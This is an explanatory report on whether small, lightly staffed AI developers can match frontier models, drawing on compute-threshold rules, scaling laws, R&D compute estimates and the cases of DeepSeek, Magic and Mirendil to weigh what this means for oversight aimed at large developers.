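# Can Small Teams Reach Frontier AI Capability, and What Follows for Oversight of Large Developers

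## What counts as a small team, as the frontier and as oversight of large developers

Governments that regulate the most capable AI systems mostly do so by regulating the companies that build them, and usually only the large ones. This approach, commonly called organization-targeted oversight, imposes licensing, reporting or safety duties on developers above a certain size, measured by computing power, revenue or spending. Many of the rules rely on a compute threshold, a level of training computation above which a legal duty or a presumption of risk applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

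Such rules rest on the assumption that new capabilities, including dangerous ones, will come first from a few organizations that a regulator can easily find. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops on regulating frontier AI held by two Washington policy centers, CSET and CNAS, wrote that if AI development continues as it has in recent years, new capabilities will probably appear first in models that take enormous amounts of computation to train. Those models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, so a rule aimed at them would automatically exempt smaller developers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that computation tracks cost, so a regulator can concentrate on the best-resourced developers and keep the burden on everyone else low.

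Toner and Fist warned that new methods might use computation differently, or use less of it. Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds only as a first filter, because some models that took little computation could still pose serious risks. If the assumption fails, the rules will not cover small developers that are capable enough to need regulation.

### How a current model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

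Researchers judge a base model by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that loss measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss falls fairly smoothly as computation grows, a pattern known as scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when the scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring.

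After pretraining, the developer may show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Kaplan writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest assistants. It used to take much less computation than pretraining. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of the computation of pretraining in most cases, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model.

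Reasoning training can produce large gains with relatively little computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI made from GPT-4o by training it to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used in pretraining, though it accounts for only part of the gain, because o1-high also spent longer reasoning before it answered. Epoch AI also noted that developers were increasing the computation used for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total. Reasoning training is attractive to small teams, but it works well only on a strong base model, which someone has to pay to train.

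The last stage is use, or inference. A single request takes far less computation than training, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can use several orders of magnitude more computation to answer their requests than it used for training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A team that wants one capable model for its own purposes doesn't need most of that computation. It can also make the model more capable without further training by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment.

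### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

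For language models there is a simple approximation, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend to developers:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, with roughly two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, would require 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The single A100 would need about 2,400 years. The rule fits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so the calculation for them includes only the active parameters.

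Experts disagree about which compute to count toward a model's total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the scaling laws describe only that. When the Commission decides whether a model presents systemic risk, it counts everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. It excludes failed experiments and exploratory research that produces only knowledge. A team that already knows how to build the model therefore needs little more compute than the official figure, but one that has to discover the method also needs compute for the experiments that fail.

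### Four kinds of smallness

A small team is a developer with few staff, whatever its compute, capital or revenue. A developer can easily be small by one of these four measures and large by another.

Imagine a firm called Larkspur with ten engineers, no product, no customers and a billion dollars from investors, nearly all of which it spends on chips. Suppose that an Nvidia H100, with its share of servers and networking, costs a round $40,000, so Larkspur gets 25,000 of them. The second way to estimate compute in the Commission's guidelines is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. With the Commission's figures for the H100, a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second and 50% utilization, Larkspur could train the invented model above in a little over three weeks. In ninety days it could perform almost 10^26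 FLOP.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than that, though the strongest may have taken more. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Even with enough compute, Larkspur might not be able to build a Claude model, because it would also need the training methods and the data. Anthropic developed its methods through a great deal of research that the 10^26 figure leaves out.

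Larkspur is tiny by staff and revenue but large by capital and compute. A duty triggered by annual revenue would not apply to it, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover its first big training run. Other combinations are possible. A university group with a grant of time on a national supercomputer has compute without capital, and a consultancy with five thousand employees and strong sales may never have trained a model.

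"Large" is also relative. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Larkspur's entire fund would cover nine or ten days at the 2026 rate. The comparison shows the scale, though it is a little unfair to Larkspur because chips last for years and big companies use much of their computation to serve customers.

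Looking ahead to 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced frontier developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. It expected their share to grow, perhaps by a lot within a few years. For now, though, an unknown team with enough money could plausibly find the hardware outside the few companies that regulators watch most closely.

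### Building on other people's work

Larkspur starts from scratch, which is more expensive than starting from an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and train them further, so a team that starts with one doesn't have to pay for pretraining. The further training, called fine-tuning, costs a small fraction of what the original model did.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, so a distilled model can be much more capable than its official compute figure suggests.

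Even a team that trains from scratch benefits from what others have learned. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability, so a tenfold gain cuts the compute needed to one tenth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. To compare models from different years, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

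### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

The frontier is the highest general capability of any AI model at a given date, and three American companies currently hold it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail well behind. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October, the leader scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released its weights, scored 46. The best models available to download, from the DeepSeek and GLM families,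 scored 32, below the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. These gaps depend heavily on the choice of tests. Under the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind instead of 12, and on the new version Kimi beat every other model in one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Three meanings of "reach the frontier"

The claim that small teams can reach the frontier may mean that they can build the world's most capable model, or that they can match today's best model after a delay. It may also mean that a small team will eventually be able to build a model with a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, however far the leading developers have advanced by then.

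Part of the confusion comes from the word "frontier". Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, from models above a certain level of risk, a group that only grows and eventually includes models far behind the state of the art. They thought the first definition was more workable for regulation because governments most needed to know what new models could do. But they granted that the underlying concern was severe risk, which favors the second definition because a dangerous model is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

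In an older projection, CNAS expected rising costs to leave an oligopoly at the frontier, but also expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to cut the cost of training a model at any given level of capability about a thousandfold within five years. At that rate, roughly fourfold a year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in five years. A team with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need a little over three years to match the leader's present model, and by then the leader would have moved further ahead. On these numbers, small teams never lead, but they eventually reach any fixed capability that the leaders have reached. Whether small teams can reach the frontier therefore depends on whether "frontier" means the leaders' current capability at any given time or a fixed level of capability.

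Rules for large developers cover every new capability when it first appears, as long as only large developers can lead. If a small team can take the lead, a capability that nobody has seen before could come from a developer with no duty to test for it or tell anyone about it.

When small teams reach a capability after large developers do, the rules still cover its first appearance. What the rules achieve then depends on the capability lag, which is the time between the first model to reach a capability and the first model from another group, here small teams, to match it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the hopeful case that responsible developers at the frontier can use this time to understand a capability and prepare defenses before it spreads. Two years might be enough to find and repair the software flaws that a new model can exploit, but two months probably would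 not be.

A fixed FLOP threshold becomes less protective against a given dangerous capability every year, because reaching that capability takes less and less compute. Heim and Koessler see this as a reason to lower thresholds over time. They also see a reason to raise them. As computation gets cheaper, more developers, including poorer ones, reach the same threshold, and a rule written for a few rich companies then burdens developers who cannot easily comply.

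## The case that scale keeps the frontier with a few organizations

The case for scale combines three claims. Models improve predictably when developers use more compute. Developing and running a frontier model takes far more compute than its final training run, because researchers also need chips for experiments and customers need chips to use the model. And any method that makes training cheaper helps large developers as well as small ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If all three are right, the best models will keep coming from the few organizations with the most chips, which is the assumption behind rules for large developers.

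### More compute makes better models

The scaling laws describe loss as a fixed floor plus two terms that shrink as the model and its training data grow:

loss = floor + A / parameters^a + B / tokens^b

Researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to the results of many training runs. Because the terms shrink as powers, each equal proportional improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If one improvement costs ten times as much as the last, the next will cost ten times as much again, and soon only a few developers can afford it.

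Benchmark scores also rise with training compute, along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the slope of this curve for MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. By that estimate, a model that answers half the questions correctly would get about 69% right with ten times the training compute.

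### The compute behind the final run

Before a developer starts the final training run for a released model, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains other models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final runs of models it released. The paper also covers two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's published models and converted it to dollars using a range of chip prices and utilization rates. By this estimate, final runs took about 23% of the disclosed research spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

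These estimates are rough. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without the Hailuo family the company's share falls to about 12%. Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does. But OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on research compute as either Chinese company, and all three spent most of the money on work other than final runs.

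The experiments are how a developer learns which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

AI research needs both researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a team with a tenth of a rival's research compute would need about 6.6 times as much labor, human or AI, to keep pace. Tadepalli took its exponents from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, and different exponents would change that number.

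Keeping a team small saves little compared with the cost of compute. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel between July and September 2026, about a sixth of its compute bill, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). A rival with almost no staff would avoid most of the payroll but would still need the chips.

The cost of serving customers is a weaker argument for scale. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A small team that keeps its model to itself can avoid this cost, but it also gives up the revenue, which at Anthropic came to $17 billion in the third quarter and more than covered the compute bill.

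### Why cheaper training leaves the gap open

Suppose a large developer has ten times as much compute as a small one, and someone publishes a method that halves the compute needed for any given capability. Both developers' effective compute doubles, and the large one still has ten times as much. To catch up, the small developer needs an advantage that the large one doesn't share.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines where a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might find an advantage. It might invent better methods, because limited compute encourages efficiency and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute on a small run. But large developers can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions, including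 the Transformer architecture behind modern language models, also save more compute on larger training runs.

A small developer might instead copy the leaders and skip the expensive search. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But a copier still has to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leaders keep making progress in the meantime. Large developers can also copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their methods and weights.

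Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. The essay's guess is that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. From limited evidence, it concludes that developers with a tenth of a leader's compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but it doesn't rule out that they could. A truly small team, which may have a hundredth of a leader's compute, should be even less likely to compete.

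Copying helps a team follow the leaders more than it helps it lead, because a leader has to find at least some things that nobody else has found and can't skip the experiments needed to find them. Even for followers, the savings are uncertain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, since others had already done the exploring. MiniMax fits that prediction, at least if Hailuo counts, but Z.ai does not.

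### How the leading developers share the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a mixed fleet's peak speed. The last column compares each fleet with the 25,000 H100s of Larkspur, the hypothetical ten-person firm with a billion dollars.

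| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of Larkspur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 70 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 63 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 48 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 40 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 25 |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same answer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The Anthropic figure depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the frontier laboratory.

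Public information on how developers divide their chips is less complete. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, as in 2024, they used about 5% of the total. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The share for research appears to have grown since. In one week of July 2026, about 12% of Anthropic's research compute went to AI-driven research and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). For the other three developers, except SpaceXAI, even total compute is hard to determine.

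The table is a year old, and the biggest buyers have grown quickly since. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, roughly triple the year before. SpaceX has started renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The five developers' share of the world's AI compute was under half at the end of 2025, but it could rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total between them, expand their compute a third faster each year than the world as a whole, and have about 80% within five years.

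A newcomer also competes with the leading developers for chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was for short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic can expect to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, partly because suppliers are willing to take on some of its risk. Under one deal, banks and investors will fund a company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom will cover losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. A ten-person firm is unlikely to get those terms.

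### The "Secret Sauce" study

Mertens and colleagues at MIT tried to measure how much of the leaders' advantage comes from compute and how much from knowing how to use it, which the figures above don't show. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. Most of the data came from Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open-weight models. They calculated training compute as six operations per parameter per token, after gathering many of the token counts by hand. For 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, they had to use estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

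They then fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Using log-odds turns the S-shaped relation between compute and score into a straight line. The period effect measures how much all developers' models improved over time at the same compute, which the study treats as shared technical progress. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models do than other models of the same size and period. This "secret sauce" includes private data, engineering skill and help from stronger teacher models. The remainder is specific to each model.

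Mertens and colleagues converted each effect into a compute multiplier by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. The last period in the data had an effect of 0.69 relative to the first, so shared progress was equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. The same calculation gives developer multipliers, relative to a pool of small developers, of about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia, 23 for the Chinese start-up 01.AI, 5 for Meta and 2 for DeepSeek. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

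The best support for the scale view comes from comparing the top models of the first and last periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B led the first, scoring 30% after a correction for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the last, scoring 85%. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them, far more than any of the efficiency factors. The improvement was 2.5 in log-odds, and compute contributed 2.9, so more compute alone could account for the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's edge over Meta added 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 for being inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

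Below the frontier, however, the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen sharply. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% after the correction for guessing was Google's Flan UL2, with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached the same score with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Shared progress and developer-specific methods contributed about equally to this reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

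Both sides can cite this study because it measures two different things. People who think the frontier belongs to large companies can cite the 5,000-fold growth in compute among the best models, while those who think small teams are the real concern can cite the 8,000-fold fall in what it takes to reach a fixed level. The findings are compatible because the leaders also used the better methods and added far more compute.

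The 8,000-fold figure needs some caution. A score of 15% after the correction means getting only about a quarter of the questions right, and the result comes from the single model that reached that score with the least compute, which may have been unusually well suited to the test. Mertens and colleagues don't publish the results behind the figure. The fiftyfold fall also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia cut down and retrained to make Minitron 4B.

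A bigger problem with the 5,000-fold figure is that it depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that is probably much too high. The estimate is 10^27.6 FLOP, about forty times the level that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed under. Even at the lowest chip price and highest utilization in Denain and Wu's main ranges, a run of that size would cost about $4.8 billion. That is almost all of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and nearly ten times Denain and Wu's estimate for all its final runs.

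This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth as much compute, scale would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 improvement, and the model would no longer look strangely inefficient. When Mertens and colleagues removed all the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, the top model became DeepSeek V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and scale was still the largest contributor.

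The 7.5 is also fairly uncertain. Ten times more compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds among the 61 larger models from major developers, compared with 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. With the coefficients for the larger models, shared progress is equivalent to using about 50 times as much compute. Overestimates for the biggest models may explain some of the difference, but it suggests that better methods matter more near the top than the 7.5 implies.

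The study also left out reasoning models because the data did not include the compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, including o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the biggest factor. Much of the progress since March 2025 has come from reasoning models, so the study may describe the present less well than the period it covers.

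### What would have to fail for a small team to lead

A small team takes the lead if its compute multiplied by its efficiency exceeds the same product for every large developer. Published methods raise efficiency equally for everyone, so a small team can make up for having less compute only with methods that the large developers lack. At the end of 2025, Larkspur had one-seventieth as many chips as OpenAI. If both used their chips in the same way, Larkspur would need methods seventy times as efficient as OpenAI's to match it.

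The two developers need not use their chips in the same way, though. If OpenAI's final training runs took only 5% of its compute, they used the equivalent of about 85,000 H100s, divided among several models. Larkspur could put all 25,000 of its chips into one run. If it already knew exactly what to do, its disadvantage would shrink from seventyfold to less than fourfold. Most of the large developer's advantage is therefore the extra compute it has to search for better methods. That advantage would matter much less if a few talented people, or a few good AI agents, could find those methods without large experiments.

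The small team would also have to keep its discovery private. The scale argument fails if large developers can't copy an important efficiency gain quickly. The "Secret Sauce" study gives some reason to think they can't always do so, because companies would not differ so much in efficiency if good methods spread immediately. But a lead that depends on secrecy may be short. Once the method gets out, a large developer might need only a few months to train a model with it, and that model would probably be better than the small team's.

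The 61-fold spread does show that an efficient newcomer can beat a larger, less efficient rival. By the study's estimates, 01.AI needed only about a fifth of Meta's compute to reach the same score. But the 61-fold figure compares Microsoft and Nvidia with a pool of small developers, who were the least efficient group on average, so it is hardly evidence that small teams have better methods. To lead the field, a newcomer has to beat even the most efficient large developers.

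The current ranking also suggests that having the most chips is not enough to lead. Anthropic now has the top-ranked model, although it had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic but is not among the three leaders. Still, by the same estimates, each of the three leaders had the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

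## The case that small teams can reach the frontier

Two start-ups have recently claimed that a small team can compete with the largest developers, for different reasons. Magic, which trains coding models, thinks better methods can replace most of the compute. Its *10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) calls algorithmic efficiency the only way forward for a developer that doesn't yet have 100,000 chips. Mirendil, which builds tools for AI research, thinks AI agents can replace most of the staff. Mirendil (2026) argues that when agents do the hands-on work, "the size of your team stops limiting ...".

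Magic believes that pretraining, reinforcement learning on agent tasks and the ability to handle very long inputs are enough to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research. Mirendil wants one person to be able to do what used to take a team, and a team to do what used to take an institution. Neither company claims to have the world's best model today, but both offer their first results as evidence that the old obstacles no longer keep small teams from reaching the frontier.

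A developer that is small in staff, compute, capital and revenue at once is still a long way from the frontier. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how one person wrote the code in the evenings and trained the model in 43 hours on rented chips. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, a benchmark for base models, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2, a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2019. Two recent training runs by Magic were about 100 and 1,000 times larger.

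### DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure

The idea that a frontier model might be cheap comes in large part from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. A month later the company released R1, which it made by training V3's base model to reason. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several math and coding tests. Anyone could download both DeepSeek models.

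The $5.6 million is the price of one successful training run. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.8 million chip-hours spent on V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company says in the same report that this leaves out its earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the reasoning training that produced R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At the $40,000 a chip assumed for Larkspur, the cluster would cost about $82 million to buy. The report lists about 200 contributors, so DeepSeek was small next to OpenAI or Google but much larger than Larkspur.

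Other Chinese companies' spending gives a rough idea of the fuller cost. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute spending as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent between $24 million and $47 million on research compute, including that run. That is four to eight times the widely quoted cost of the final run alone, but no more than about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so DeepSeek's result remains impressive.

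The US government disputes the figure for another reason. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying American models' outputs in bulk and training on them. The agencies claimed this let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

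Even if the agencies are right, the chips ran for the same number of hours. But DeepSeek would have acquired part of its models' ability from developers who had paid to create it, and a team without such a source couldn't expect to repeat the result at the same price. Osmonbekov also quotes Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at Futurum Group, who argues that Chinese developers, short of chips because of US export controls, found algorithms that made attention about ten times simpler to compute. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Both explanations could be true, but of the two, only better algorithms could help a small team take the lead rather than follow.

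### Magic's base models

Magic has cut compute much further than DeepSeek, at least for base models. It trained one for about $0.5 million, using 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. This model predicted text roughly as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the prices implied by Magic's figures, DeepSeek's run would cost between $24 million and $31 million.

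Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger. The resulting model did better on code, research papers and math solutions than all four open-weight base models that Magic tested. Magic estimates that matching it with DeepSeek's methods would cost more than $100 million. The run used about a sixth as much compute as the EU's threshold.

The comparison uses bits per byte, a form of pretraining loss. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the less likely it considered the token that actually came next, the more bits it takes to record that token:

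bits per byte = −(sum of log2 of the probability given to each actual token) / (number of bytes of text)

A token adds one bit to the total if the model gave it a 50% chance, and two bits if the model gave it a 25% chance. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text makes the comparison fair between models that split text into tokens differently. An uncompressed byte is eight bits, so a model that scores 0.202 bits per byte on some code could in principle compress it to about a fortieth of its size.

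A model can predict text from memory if it has seen it before, so Magic looked for material that would be new to its models. For code, it used its own codebase and private code acquired from other start-ups. For research, it chose recent papers with few citations. To test reasoning, it had Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, write step-by-step solutions to private math problems, and kept those with correct answers. Magic then removed documents that overlapped with its training data, including any that shared a run of 96 characters. It couldn't check its rivals' training data, but a leak there would have made the rivals look better. The hosting company Fireworks confirmed the rivals' scores with its own software.

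| Held-out text (lower is better) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, $0.5 million run | Magic, $4 million run | Magic's compute advantage over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48x |
| Solutions to math problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127x |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 120x |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.383 | 48x |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 0.406 | 29x |
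| Math papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 21x |

To get the last column, Magic fitted a curve to its own models' losses, found the compute at which the curve reaches DeepSeek's loss, and divided DeepSeek's compute by that amount. The "fiftyfold" saving is for code. The advantage is more than twice as large for computer science papers and less than half as large for math papers, where the cheaper model was clearly worse than DeepSeek's. It also depends on the rival, and on the math solutions Magic's advantage over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was only 15x. Kimi K3 wrote all of those solutions, so a model scores better on that test if it is good at predicting Kimi's style.

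Magic cares most about coding and AI research, and it deliberately gave low priority to subjects such as local news, sports and facts about notable people. A developer building a general-purpose model might therefore save much less than fiftyfold.

The ratios are also sensitive to small errors, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. On private code, ten times the compute lowered Magic's loss only from 0.202 to 0.194. If DeepSeek's measured loss were off by 0.002, or 1%, the 48-fold advantage would change by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, which would still leave Magic far ahead.

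A more serious problem is that Magic's cost figures, like DeepSeek's, cover only the final runs. Magic trained three earlier large models while developing its methods. Those three and the two latest ones took about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 86% of what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro alone. Magic also tested each proposed change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, because many ideas that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. DeepSeek had to run experiments too, so a comparison of total costs would probably still favor Magic. But a newcomer that had to discover these methods for itself would need to spend far more than $0.5 million.

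Most of Magic's lead is very recent. By its own measurements, its methods became 1.9 times as efficient between late 2024 and early 2026, then improved by a further factor of 11 by July and a further factor of 24 by September. In July they were still slightly less efficient than Nvidia's. Magic attributes the progress to dozens of changes in model architecture, training algorithms, training objective and data, whose effects multiply. It hasn't published its methods, which helps it keep the advantage to itself. Still, if one team can gain so much in two months, another may be able to do the same.

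Magic doesn't give its headcount. It describes itself as probably the smallest team in the world that trains models with a trillion parameters.

### One researcher at Mirendil

In October 2026 Mirendil announced that just one researcher, working with AI agents, had built the coding model Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. The small staff is the main result, but the compute figure is also informative. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), it includes the agents' usage, data processing and preliminary experiments as well as the final run. That makes it a better guide to a project's cost than DeepSeek's $5.6 million or Magic's $0.5 million.

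The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures, while the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the project began with an empty code repository and general open-source libraries such as PyTorch. All the training data came from public sources such as GitHub and the web. Mirendil used no synthetic data and no distillation, so the accusation that US agencies made against DeepSeek doesn't apply.

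Mirendil compared five base models on seven outside code repositories that it had not used in training. Mirendil-Base came second with an average loss of 0.222, ahead of Nemotron, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 came first with 0.193, but it is a far bigger project, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi.

Mirendil-Base is second to Kimi K3 by only 0.029, but Magic's results suggest that the gap is much wider than this number implies. Magic's own models needed about 145 times as much compute to lower their loss on its private code by a similar amount, from 0.222 to 0.194. Magic used different code, so this is only a rough guide to how far Mirendil-Base is behind. Mirendil is also training two larger versions, which were 80% and 19% complete in October and were improving as the company expected.

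The test covers a narrow skill, predicting code. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, doing this well doesn't establish whether a model can deliver a working software fix, which requires a different kind of test. The ranking is also limited evidence of ability in subjects other than code.

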